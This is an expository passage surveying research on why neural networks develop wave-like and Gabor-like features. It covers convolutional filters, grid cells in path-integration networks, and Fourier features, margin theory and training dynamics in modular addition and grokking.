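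A convolutional network's filters are localized partly by design. AlexNet's first filters were 11 pixels wide, so no stripe could be longer than that. To test whether the data can localize filters without this limit, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, connected each of 100 neurons to every pixel of artificial 28-by-28 images. The network had to distinguish images that varied over short distances from images that varied over longer ones. When the images had sharp edges, about half the neurons developed localized weights, and the rest learned combinations of full-width waves. When the images were replaced with blurrier ones that had exactly the same correlations but followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, all the neurons learned full-width waves.

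Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out why for a single neuron early in training. Let a be the correlation between one pixel and the neuron's total input. Training pushes up that pixel's weight by an amount proportional to

$$\varphi(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[X\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{aX}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)\right]$$

where X is the pixel's value, scaled to variance 1, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. A second term limits the overall size of the weights. If pixel values follow a bell curve, φ(a) is about 0.80a, a straight line. Each wave then grows or shrinks at its own rate, and the waves that grow fastest dominate. If every pixel is either fully black or fully white, the push rises faster than a straight line. Going from a = 0.5 to a = 0.9 multiplies it by 2.2 instead of 1.8. A region where the weights are already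 slightly stronger therefore pulls ahead of the rest, and the result is a localized bump.

### Whether networks need these filters

In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of this image classifier into families. The first layer contained mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, though these were messier than in other networks, perhaps because the training signal reached the early layers poorly. The Gabor filters usually came in pairs with opposite signs. Neurons in the next layer add both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark and are less sensitive to its exact position. Pizza networks similarly combine opposite-signed neurons to compute absolute values.

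Yosinski and colleagues tested how useful the filters are for a new task. They split ImageNet's categories randomly in half and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the categories. Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy. Later layers transferred less well, especially when the categories were instead split into man-made and natural objects. These results show that the early filters are not specific to one set of categories, but not that they would suit every kind of image, since both halves were ordinary photographs.

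When Yosinski and colleagues froze random filters in the first layer instead, accuracy dropped quickly. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) found almost no drop with VGG, a later deep network design, trained on small images from CIFAR-10, apparently because the later layers compensated. Yosinski and colleagues had warned that random filters might work much better in other settings.

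Chowers and Weiss also trained networks on random labels, which no filter could help predict on new images. They measured the first layer's sensitivity to each principal component of the image patches, which is roughly its sensitivity to each frequency. These profiles peaked at intermediate frequencies, and the profiles for true and random labels correlated at 0.90 to 0.96. The filters' usefulness for recognising objects can't explain that match.

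Their explanation comes from a simplified network without any cut-off at zero. If $p_i$ is the typical strength of component i in the images, its sensitivity after t training steps of size η is proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta p_i^2)^t}{p_i}$$

For strong, low-frequency components, the numerator is soon close to 1, and the sensitivity falls as $1/p_i$. Weak, high-frequency components have barely begun to grow, so the sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. With the number of steps fitted, the formula's profile had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the profiles of real networks. The formula does not include the labels, because hardly any single component of a small patch is correlated with what the photograph shows.

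This explains the frequencies of the filters but not their shape. The measure sums the sensitivity of all the filters, so a set of full-width waves can have the same profile as a set of Gabor filters. Many of the networks also had filters only three pixels wide, too small to show a recognisable Gabor pattern.

### Other methods and vision transformers

Some methods do not learn localized filters, even from natural images. Lufkin and colleagues name principal component analysis, autoencoders without added constraints, and restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network that learns the distribution of its data. But *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* reports that one such machine learned filters fairly similar to independent components. The correlations between pixels had been removed before training, which may explain the difference,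 since strong correlations favour full-width waves.

Vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a token with a single learned linear map. The top principal components of that map's filters looked like plausible basic patterns for describing the detail in a patch. These components are weaker evidence of waves than AlexNet's individual filters, because principal component analysis can produce waves from any smoothly varying data. The model also learned a vector for each patch position. Positions in the same row or column had similar vectors, and a sinusoidal pattern sometimes appeared on larger grids.

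### Networks trained to ignore shifts

Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022), in *Bispectral Neural Networks*, obtained full-width waves from natural photographs by changing the training goal. They took 100 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and made shifted copies of each, wrapping pixels that moved off one side around to the other. The network had to produce the same output for every copy of a patch, while keeping enough information in its first layer to reconstruct the patch.

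One way to ignore shifts is to record only the strength of each wave, because a shift changes only the phases. But the phases contain much of what distinguishes one image from another. The bispectrum keeps the relations between them by multiplying the Fourier coefficients in threes:

$$B_{j,k}=X_j\,X_k\,\overline{X_{j+k}}$$

The bar reverses the sign of the phase. If a shift turns the wave of frequency 1 by 30 degrees, it turns those of frequencies 2 and 3 by 60 and 90 degrees. In the product for frequencies 1 and 2, the changes cancel, since 30 + 60 − 90 = 0. Apart from some special cases, two signals have the same bispectrum only if one is a shifted copy of the other. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) notes that no simpler quantity of this kind preserves as much information.

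Sanborn and colleagues built the triple product into the network but let training set the first layer's weights. The weights started random and became two-dimensional Fourier waves across the whole patch. When the copies were rotations instead of shifts, the weights resembled disk harmonics, which are waves that run around a circle. The network's output also stayed constant when handwritten digits, which it had never seen in training, were shifted or rotated.

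To check that the bispectral rotation network ignored only rotation, the researchers started from random pixels and adjusted them until the network's output matched its output for a chosen digit. Every attempt produced a rotated copy of that digit. Two leading image networks that also ignore rotations failed this test, because noisy or unrelated images could produce the same output as a digit. However, they classified rotated digits slightly more accurately, at 98.9 and 99.3 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for the bispectral network followed by an ordinary classifier.

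Natural images therefore don't always lead to Gabor filters. Training on similar patches produces localized stripes when the goal is a sparse code and full-width waves when the goal is to ignore wrap-around shifts. The full-width waves are partly due to the network's design, though. The network computes the third factor in each product by multiplying two rows of weights entry by entry, and multiplying two complex Fourier waves this way gives another such wave, so waves fit this design unusually well.

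### What researchers predicted beforehand

Sanborn and colleagues expected the Fourier waves for shifts and hypothesised the disk harmonics for rotations, so both count as predictions, though the design made them more likely. The case that Gabor-like filters were predicted is weaker. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had argued that the brain detects edges because they are "suspicious coincidences", and that its detectors should be as independent as possible. Bell and Sejnowski reasoned that if Barlow was right, independent component analysis should produce edge detectors, and it did. But Barlow was explaining cells that researchers had already found, and Olshausen and Field had already published similar filters before Bell and Sejnowski's result.

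Two of the newer theories made riskier predictions. Chowers and Weiss developed their formula after noticing how similar the profiles were, then used it to predict what would happen with altered data. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes by the strength of a single component, which made the labels depend on it. As expected, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that filters would not localize when images depart strongly from a bell curve only because their overall contrast varies, as when each is a Gaussian pattern made fainter or stronger at random. Earlier work had treated such departures as a sign that filters would localize, but simulations with many neurons matched the new prediction.

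In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons a few layers into InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The researchers had not expected these high-low frequency detectors and were at first confused by what they did. The detectors seem to help the network find the boundary of an object against a blurred background.

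## Navigation networks and grid cells

Wave patterns also appear in the brain. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, a region central to memory and navigation. As an animal moves around a room, each grid cell fires at many separate places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Researchers discovered the cells in rats in 2005 and later found them in other mammals. Since 2018, several groups have reported that artificial networks trained to keep track of location develop the same pattern. These reports started a long dispute over whether the pattern comes from the task or from choices the researchers made.

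### Three waves make a triangular lattice

A plane wave on a floor is a set of parallel stripes, and three such waves are enough to produce the lattice. Lian and Burkitt (2021), in *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs*, describe the firing of a grid cell at position r as

$$E(\mathbf r)=\frac23\left[\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\left(\frac{4\pi}{\sqrt3\,\lambda}\;\mathbf u_j\cdot(\mathbf r-\mathbf r_0)\right)+\frac12\right]$$

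Here λ is the distance between neighbouring firing places, r₀ is one of those places, and the three u's are directions 120 degrees apart. A cosine wave looks the same when its direction is reversed, so the stripes cross at 60 degrees. The constants keep the result between 0 and 1:

| Position | The three cosines | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Halfway between neighbouring lattice points | 1, −1, −1 | 0.11 |
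| Centre of a triangle | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 |

Two waves at right angles would give a square lattice instead.

Grid cells come in groups called modules, of which a rat has only a handful. All cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Because the lattice repeats, the activity of one module narrows the animal's position only to a set of regularly spaced points, much as a remainder narrows a number only to a set of regularly spaced values. Combining several modules with different spacings narrows the position further.

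### Tracking position from movement

Path integration is working out where you are from your own movements, without landmarks. Someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells are used for path integration in the brain. In one experiment, a genetic change disrupted the grid cells of mice but spared other spatial cells, and this made the mice worse at path integration.

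Waves suit the task for the same reason that they suit modular addition. If a wave's stripes are 24 centimetres apart, a step of 6 centimetres straight across them turns the wave by 90 degrees, wherever the step begins. The network can therefore use one rule per movement:

$$g(x+\Delta x)=W(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

where g(x) is the list of firing rates at position x and W is a matrix that depends only on the movement. A code with a separate cell for every location would also be easy to update, but it would need far more cells. According to Dorrell and Whittington, theorists had proposed a periodic code for position before anyone discovered grid cells, though they expected square lattices.

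### The first reports

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Training also penalised large weights and high activity. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, although nothing in the input was periodic. These places usually formed a rectangular lattice in a square arena and a more triangular one in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Real grid cells usually keep their triangular lattice even in a square box.

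Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a larger network on a different target in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*. Its output units imitated head direction cells and place cells, the latter being neurons in the hippocampus that typically fire at one location in a small room. In a layer just before the output, 129 of 512 units had significant hexagonal symmetry, and 100 retrained networks gave similar proportions. The grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, so each was about 1.5 times the one before, close to the ratio in rodents. But the pattern appeared only with regularisation such as dropout, which here silenced a random half of that layer's units at each step.

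Banino and colleagues also built the network into an agent that searched for goals in virtual mazes. When they silenced the most grid-like units in the agent's record of the goal, its average score fell to 126, compared with 153 when they silenced other units, so the agent made some use of the grid-like units. It is less certain that these units are grid cells, because Sorscher and colleagues later found that the units' grid scores, a measure of hexagonal symmetry, were no higher than those of smoothed random noise.

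### A theory based on the targets

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, proposed an explanation of when lattices appear, which Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) extended in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They considered one hidden unit whose activity at every location forms a list g. The matrix P contains the target activity of every output unit at every location. The best g solves

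$$\min_g\;\lVert P-gg^{\top}P\rVert^2+\sigma(g)\qquad\text{with } g^{\top}g=1$$

The first term measures how badly the targets can be reconstructed from g, and σ(g) penalises negative activity.

Without the penalty, the best g is the strongest principal component of the targets. If the similarity of the target code at two locations depends only on how far apart they are, the components are plane waves, for the same reason that the months lie on a circle. The strength of each wave is the power of the target code at that frequency.

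The researchers then gave each output unit a centre-surround target, which is high at the unit's preferred location and dips below zero in a ring around it. Most of the power in these targets is at one wavelength, in every direction. Waves of that wavelength reconstruct the targets equally well whatever their direction, and so does any mixture of them. The penalty on negative activity favours three waves at 60 degrees, because their sum has high peaks but shallow troughs. The sum's lowest point is 1.22 standard deviations below the average, compared with 1.41 for a single wave and 2 for two waves at right angles.

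The theory also explains the earlier results. With broad targets, only a few long waves parallel to the walls fit into the arena, which gives square lattices like Cueva and Wei's. With narrower targets and no penalty, the units learn irregular mixtures like those of Banino and colleagues. Sorscher and colleagues obtained square, irregular and hexagonal patterns in three different network designs, one of which received no velocity input and did no path integration.

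### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, optimizer, target encoding and random seed. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which biased the test towards finding them. They counted a network as a path integrator if its average error was under 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

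Most of the networks learned to track position, but few met this lenient standard for grids. The target code made the difference:

| Target code | Grids |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates, or distance and angle | No |
| Gaussian bumps | No |
| Difference of two Gaussians of equal height | No |
| Difference of two Gaussians, heights tuned to the theory | 1 of 1,086 runs did as well as the difference of softmaxes |
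| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with varied widths and several bumps per unit | No |

The one successful run among the 1,086 failed when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with two other random seeds.

Sorscher and colleagues' papers described the target as a narrow Gaussian minus a wide one of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which first scales each bump so that its values add up to 1 across the output units. This scaling changes which frequency is strongest. In one dimension, if the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one and equally high, the power is 1 at frequency 0 (the constant part) and only 0.14 at the peak away from 0. If the wide bump is half as high, so that the two have equal areas, the power is 0 at frequency 0 and 0.22 at the peak. A single Gaussian always has its maximum power at frequency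 0.

Even with the difference of softmaxes, a modest change in the width of the bumps could make the grids disappear. The width also set the spacing of the lattice, so the models do not predict that spacing. Almost every network developed only one spacing, whereas the brain has several. The result in the last row of the table most weakens the comparison with the brain, because real place cells vary in width and often fire at several locations. Networks trained with these more realistic targets tracked position just as accurately but did not develop grids.

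### The reply and the response to it

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group read the criticism as being about undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already explained when grids appear and when they don't. The group also reported that the grids were robust to the width of the targets, and that Gaussian targets could produce lattices with the right settings.

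Schaeffer and colleagues disputed both results. The reply had tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. They tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres in equally large networks and again found that grids appeared at some widths but not others. The new code for Gaussian targets used a more elaborate network, similar to Banino and colleagues', and produced square lattices. These disappeared with less dropout, a lower learning rate or a different optimizer, although the network could still path integrate. In the original, simpler networks, no Gaussian target width from 5 to 50 centimetres produced lattices beyond what smoothed noise would show.

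The two groups agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues describe centre-surround outputs and nonnegative activity as essential for hexagonal grids, so they do not claim that path integration is enough. But one of the paper's highlights mentions only path integration and nonnegative firing, and Schaeffer and colleagues object to the impression this gives. Dorrell and Whittington think that sensitivity to settings is not fatal, since the brain could use the right ones. They consider the target code a more serious problem, because Gaussians fit real place cells better than centre-surround curves do.

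### Deriving grids from stated constraints

Path integration does affect one aspect of the result, the orientation of the lattices. Dorrell and Whittington point out that models without it produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which does not happen within a real module. Adding path integration aligns them. A shared lattice is inefficient if the only aim is to encode position, because two locations that produce the same response in one cell then do so in every cell in the module. However, it makes the position estimate easy to update, because a given movement always shifts activity from a given cell to the same other cell.

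Dorrell and Whittington separated the effects of two conditions by computing the best code directly, with nonnegative activity of fixed total strength. One condition was whether the code had to obey the update rule with W. The other was how the objective rewarded telling locations apart. A linear objective keeps rewarding extra separation between locations that are already easy to distinguish. A nonlinear one stops doing so and concentrates on the locations that are still confused. With few neurons, the results were:

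| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered firing places | Several grid modules |

When there were more neurons than locations to distinguish, place cells were best in all four cases, so grids also depend on a shortage of neurons. The update rule explains the waves, because Dorrell and colleagues had proved that it forces the code to consist of a small number of waves.

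In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues also obtained several modules by training networks without any target code. The training objective required path integration, kept the network's activity at different locations well separated and limited the capacity of the code. It also required equal steps through the room to produce equal changes in the network's activity. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) derives hexagonal grids from a similar requirement in several types of recurrent network. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks with Gaussian targets developed lattices only with this requirement.

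### Whether the networks use the grids

In Sorscher and colleagues' networks, silencing the most grid-like units seriously damaged path integration, while silencing the least grid-like ones had little effect. The network's stable states lay on a torus, and movement shifted the activity along it.

Dorrell and Whittington describe two later studies of similar networks in which the tracking seemed to depend on band cells, whose activity forms parallel stripes. The networks could path integrate without their grid cells. Chu and colleagues explained how in a 2025 analysis. The network splits the problem into two one-dimensional ones, and for each it moves a bump of activity around a ring of units as the animal moves along that dimension. It then combines the bands into grids because grids help it match its training targets. On this account, the network computes with waves, but the triangular lattice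 is mostly a by-product of the output it has to produce. The brain appears to work differently, since recordings suggest that grid cells themselves pass activity along through partner cells tuned to a direction of movement.

A close match to brain recordings isn't enough to show which model is right. The units in Sorscher and colleagues' networks predicted the activity of 778 recorded entorhinal neurons almost as well as neurons from other animals did, but so did random patterns with the same averages and correlations as the recordings.

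### A test for convergent results

Different networks can arrive at the same representation even if the task does not require it. The grid cell dispute suggests a test, which is to vary the choices that the task leaves open, such as the target code, the optimizer and the random seed. The shared result counts as a prediction from the task only if it still appears after these changes. Path integration does not predict hexagonal grids, because thousands of networks solved the task without them. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) also reports grids in a vision network that had no memory and therefore could not add up movements. The lattice was hexagonal only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each update, and was otherwise four-sided.

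When some of these choices are conditions of a theory, a fair test holds them fixed and varies the rest. Sorscher and colleagues' theory partly passes this test, since its predictions held in three network designs, but most networks trained on differences of Gaussians within the range the theory allows did not develop grids.

Waves can be predicted from the task much more reliably in modular addition, where they appeared across very different network designs and training settings. Only the particular frequencies changed with the random seed, so those can't be predicted from the task.

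An advantage of the newer derivations of grid cells is that several groups reached them with different formulas. But all the researchers knew the answer in advance and could adjust their constraints until hexagons appeared. Predictions about other features of the cells are a stricter test, and the results so far are mixed. Dorrell and colleagues' theory predicts that neighbouring modules should be rotated by small angles relative to each other, which agrees with recordings. But theories of this kind generally predict regular, densely packed lattices in three dimensions, whereas the grid cells of animals moving through three-dimensional space seem to fire at irregularly scattered places.

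## Why training arrives at waves, and what theory predicts beforehand

Gromov wrote weights by hand that perform modular addition using waves. A memorised table can perform it too, so the task alone doesn't explain why training arrives at waves. Researchers have since derived the waves from a symmetry of the network's output, from the size of its weights, from the earliest stage of training and from the statistics of the training data. Most of these derivations came after experiments had revealed the waves, so a harder test of each theory is whether it also predicts something nobody had yet observed.

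### Networks that ignore a symmetry

In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti and colleagues prove that some networks must contain waves. The theorem applies to networks whose output stays the same when a group acts on the input. For example, the group might shift a list of p values by one place, moving the last value to the front. The theorem also requires that the function a network computes determine its weights almost completely. Two sets of weights that have the same size and compute the same function may differ only by a rotation of each neuron's weights. The weights are complex numbers, so for shifts a rotation multiplies all of a neuron's weights by a single complex number of size 1.

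For shifts the proof is short. Shifting the input one place affects a neuron exactly as shifting its weights one place the other way would. The network ignores the shift, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones. They must therefore equal the original weights multiplied by some number r of size 1, which means that each weight is r times the one before it. After p steps the list is back where it began, so $r^p=1$ and r is $e^{2\pi ik/p}$ for some whole number k. The weights are

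$$w_n=w_0\,e^{2\pi ikn/p},$$

a wave of frequency k. With p = 4 and k = 1, for example, they are 1, i, −1 and −i. The input 3, 1, 0, 0 gives 3 + i, and the shifted input 0, 3, 1, 0 gives −1 + 3i. Both have a squared size of 10, so a neuron that outputs the squared size cannot tell them apart.

For groups in which the order of operations matters, the same argument leads to irreducible representations. If the neurons' weights are also orthogonal and there are enough neurons, the first layer contains the group's entire Fourier transform. The conditions hold for many single neurons and for networks like Sanborn and colleagues' bispectral networks. They also hold for the first layer of a deep network under further assumptions.

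Marchetti and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks on pairs of random signals, where an unknown group operation turned one signal into the other. They then reconstructed the group's multiplication table from the weights for three groups, including the symmetries of a triangle. This usually still worked when they added moderate noise to the signals, which shows that the result holds under small errors. But the training objective directly rewarded invariance and perpendicular weights, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training meets the theory's conditions.

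The theorem also assumes invariance and doesn't explain how training achieves it. It doesn't cover attention, real-valued weights or localized waves such as Gabor filters. Its connection to modular addition is therefore loose. The sum a + b has an invariance, since it stays the same if a goes up by 1 and b goes down by 1, but the transformers that learned to add have attention and real weights.

### The widest margin

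*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) works out which weights give the widest margin for their size in a network with one layer of squaring neurons, trained on every pair of numbers mod a prime p. A network's margin is the smallest amount by which the right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong answer on any input. Scaling up the weights widens the margin, so margins have to be compared at a fixed total weight size. According to an earlier theorem, as weight decay shrinks toward zero, the weights that minimise the loss approach the widest margin possible for their size.

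Each neuron adds $(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$ to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are its three lists of weights. The proof first replaces the best wrong answer with the average wrong answer. The average lead then splits into a separate contribution from each neuron, proportional to

$$\sum_{k\neq0}\hat u(k)\,\hat v(k)\,\hat w(-k)$$

where the hats mark Fourier transforms. The limit on weight size fixes the sum of all the squared strengths. Suppose a neuron divides this budget equally between two frequencies. Each strength falls to 0.71 of what it would be at a single frequency, so each product of three strengths falls to 0.35, and the two products add up to only 0.71. A neuron therefore contributes most when it puts everything into one frequency.

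The average hides the most dangerous rivals, however. A single wave gives the nearest wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The second step removes this problem by combining all the frequencies, because for every wrong answer, off by d,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{p}=-\frac12$$

All the wrong answers now get the same score, so the highest wrong score equals the average wrong score, and no network of the same size can have a wider margin.

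The full theorem applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In any such network with the widest margin, each neuron's three lists are cosines of the same frequency and height, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's formula. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Squaring neurons can also memorise the whole table, but the theorem rules out that solution because its margin is narrower.

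When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks on addition mod 71, the margin approached the predicted value, and almost all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency. ReLU neurons trained with ordinary weight decay typically had about 90 per cent of their squared strength at one frequency. A companion article, *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), reports how the neurons divided among the frequencies for p = 23 and p = 71. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the argument to sums of more than two numbers. With three inputs, the best neurons consist of four cosines of the same frequency and height, one for each input and one for the answer, and the widest margin is 3/(16p(p − 1)).

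### Why transformers use so few frequencies

Transformers do not fit the prediction that every frequency appears. The one Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. It had 512 neurons and the theorem requires only 448, so a shortage of neurons does not obviously explain the missing frequencies, although the theorem applies to a simpler design.

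Morwani and colleagues' version of the theorem for other groups also seems to fail. For rearrangements of five objects, it predicts that networks learn every representation except the trivial one, but Chughtai and colleagues' networks mostly learned two. This failure is less informative because the theorem only covers networks with at least 1,190 neurons for that group, and the simpler of those networks had 128.

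Using every frequency would give the right answer about twice the lead for the same total wave strength. With five equally strong waves, the mod-113 network's right answer leads by 2.41, or 0.48 per wave. With all 56, it would lead by 56.5, or 1.01 per wave. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* confirms the benefit for addition mod 23, using 128 neurons with preset waves. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and less than a trillionth with all 11.

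Trained networks may use fewer neurons because of how weight decay measures size. Morwani and colleagues' measure adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight sizes. A squaring neuron's output also grows as the cube of its weight size, so a given total output has the same measured size however the neurons share it. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead. Doubling one neuron's weights then makes its output eight times as large but its penalty only four times as large, which favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones.

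For a single layer of ReLU neurons, the output and the weight penalty both grow as the square of the weights' scale, so using fewer frequencies doesn't reduce the penalty. Learned embeddings add another set of weights before the neurons, and using fewer frequencies then does reduce it. This would fit McCracken and colleagues' unexplained finding that a one-layer network used every frequency until they added learned embeddings or another layer. A transformer would then use enough frequencies to suppress the wrong answers but few enough to keep the penalty low. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so this remains a conjecture.

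### The order of learning

The invariance and margin theorems describe finished networks. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) follows a network from the start of training. The network has one layer of squaring neurons and tiny starting weights. It receives two numbers, a and b, each encoded as a chosen list of p values shifted by that number of places, and has to output the list shifted by a + b places.

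While the weights are tiny, the neurons barely affect the output and so barely affect each other. Each neuron's weights change direction much faster than they grow, turning towards whatever best matches the remaining error. The measure of that match contains the same product of three Fourier strengths as Morwani and colleagues' margin, but it also depends on the strengths of the waves in the chosen list. The best possible match at a frequency is proportional to the cube of its strength in the list, so the neurons turn towards the strongest wave.

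After a long delay, some of the neurons suddenly grow and fit the strongest wave, and the loss drops. That wave then disappears from the remaining error, and the other neurons start to learn the next strongest. The loss at each stage is the sum of the squared strengths of the waves not yet learned, divided by p.

Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20 and a list made of three cosines, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The formulas give:

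| Waves learned so far | Loss | Next frequency | Shortest wait (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100 + 25 + 6.25)/20 = 6.56 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (25 + 6.25)/20 = 1.56 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 6.25/20 = 0.31 | 5 | 64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | | |

The waits are lower limits, and the ratios assume that the unused neurons are equally small at the start of each wait. In practice, those neurons may have grown before a later wait begins, which would shorten it.

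Six neurons are enough to learn one wave as well as possible, so 18 are enough for three waves, and the experiment used 18. The trained network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its neurons formed a group for each frequency, with their phases spread out. A numerical simulation of the theory closely matched the real training.

The approximation has been proved to match training exactly only for a much simpler linear network. For modular addition, the analysis also assumes that all the neurons for a frequency start growing together. It covers only two-layer networks, and real loss curves often have no visible steps. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues later extended the predicted order to other groups.

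### Competition inside a neuron

When each number is an arbitrary symbol, all the frequencies tie and the starting weights decide. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows all the frequencies in a single squaring neuron, whose random starting weights contain a little of each. For one frequency, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D its misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. In the finished network D is zero. While all the weights are tiny,

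$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

and training pulls D towards zero at the same time. A frequency grows faster the stronger and better aligned it already is. The frequencies do not affect one another at this stage, so they are in a race.

Suppose three frequencies start equally strong, with misalignments of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Under these equations, when the first frequency's output strength has grown a hundredfold, the second's has grown about ninefold and the third's has not quite doubled. The third shrinks at first because the cosine of 120 degrees is negative. Alignment happens early. By the time the second frequency's output strength has doubled, its misalignment has fallen from 60 degrees to about 3.5.

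The paper proves that if all the frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. In experiments with fully random weights, the dominant frequency usually had a comparatively large starting strength and a small misalignment. With ReLU neurons, one frequency still dominates, but its multiples also gain a little strength.

The paper also connects this race to the margin theory. While the weights are tiny, lowering the loss is almost the same as widening the correct answer's average lead over wrong answers. The first step of Morwani and colleagues' proof therefore describes early training as well as the final state.

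This theory can explain why each neuron has a single frequency, but not why a whole transformer uses so few. If each of 512 neurons ended up with one of 56 frequencies independently, each frequency would have about nine neurons, and all 56 would probably be used. Something else must remove most of the frequencies or make the neurons' frequencies depend on each other. Shared embeddings could do this, because many neurons receive the same waves as input.

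### Three stages of grokking

The same paper uses this race to explain grokking. The researchers trained a ReLU network on three quarters of the pairs mod 23, with strong weight decay, and divided the training into three stages.

In the first stage the network memorised the training pairs. It adds the weights for a and b, so a + b and b + a always get the same answer, and it first learned the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set. After about 1,000 steps it got these right and all the other training pairs wrong, but by the end of the stage it had learned the rest too. Its test accuracy was then about 70 per cent, but only because most test pairs had their mirror image in the training set. It got every other test pair wrong. By then each neuron already had a leading frequency, surrounded by weaker ones.

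In the second stage the loss still pushed the weights up, while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies. The test loss fell sharply. From around step 10,000 the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated and the weights shrank. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 100 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues had also described a final cleanup by weight decay. The new account adds that memorisation already produces rough waves, at least in this network. The evidence for the three stages comes from observing one training set-up, and the proofs about the race cover only early training on the full table. The account can't explain every case, because Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay.

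### Deriving the waves from the training data

Most of these analyses rewrite the weights as waves at the outset, which is a natural step only for someone who already expects waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training examples instead. For each first number x, they tabulate how often each second number y occurs together with each answer z. They call this table a probability signature. For x = 1 in addition mod 3, with a row for each y and a column for each z, it is

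$$\Phi_1=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This table shifts any list of three values by one place and divides it by 3. The tables for the other first numbers shift the list by zero or two places. When the weights are small, these tables determine the largest data-dependent part of the change in the input weights. The Fourier waves are the patterns that every shift only multiplies by a constant, so each wave grows or shrinks independently of the rest. How fast a wave grows in one of a neuron's three lists of weights depends on the product of its strengths in the other two.

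Weight decay sets a minimum growth rate, and waves that grow more slowly shrink to nothing. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 neurons on 80 per cent of the pairs mod 113, with random answers for a tenth of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network learned the random answers and got every test pair wrong. With a suitable amount, it generalised and did not learn the random answers, and with too much it learned nothing. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were dominated by one frequency.

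They also tested whether the simplified equations pick the right frequency for each neuron. They ran the equations and the real training from the same starting weights, with 50 neurons and p = 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations gave the same frequency for 93 per cent of those. Guessing would be right only about a third of the time, since there are three frequencies mod 7.

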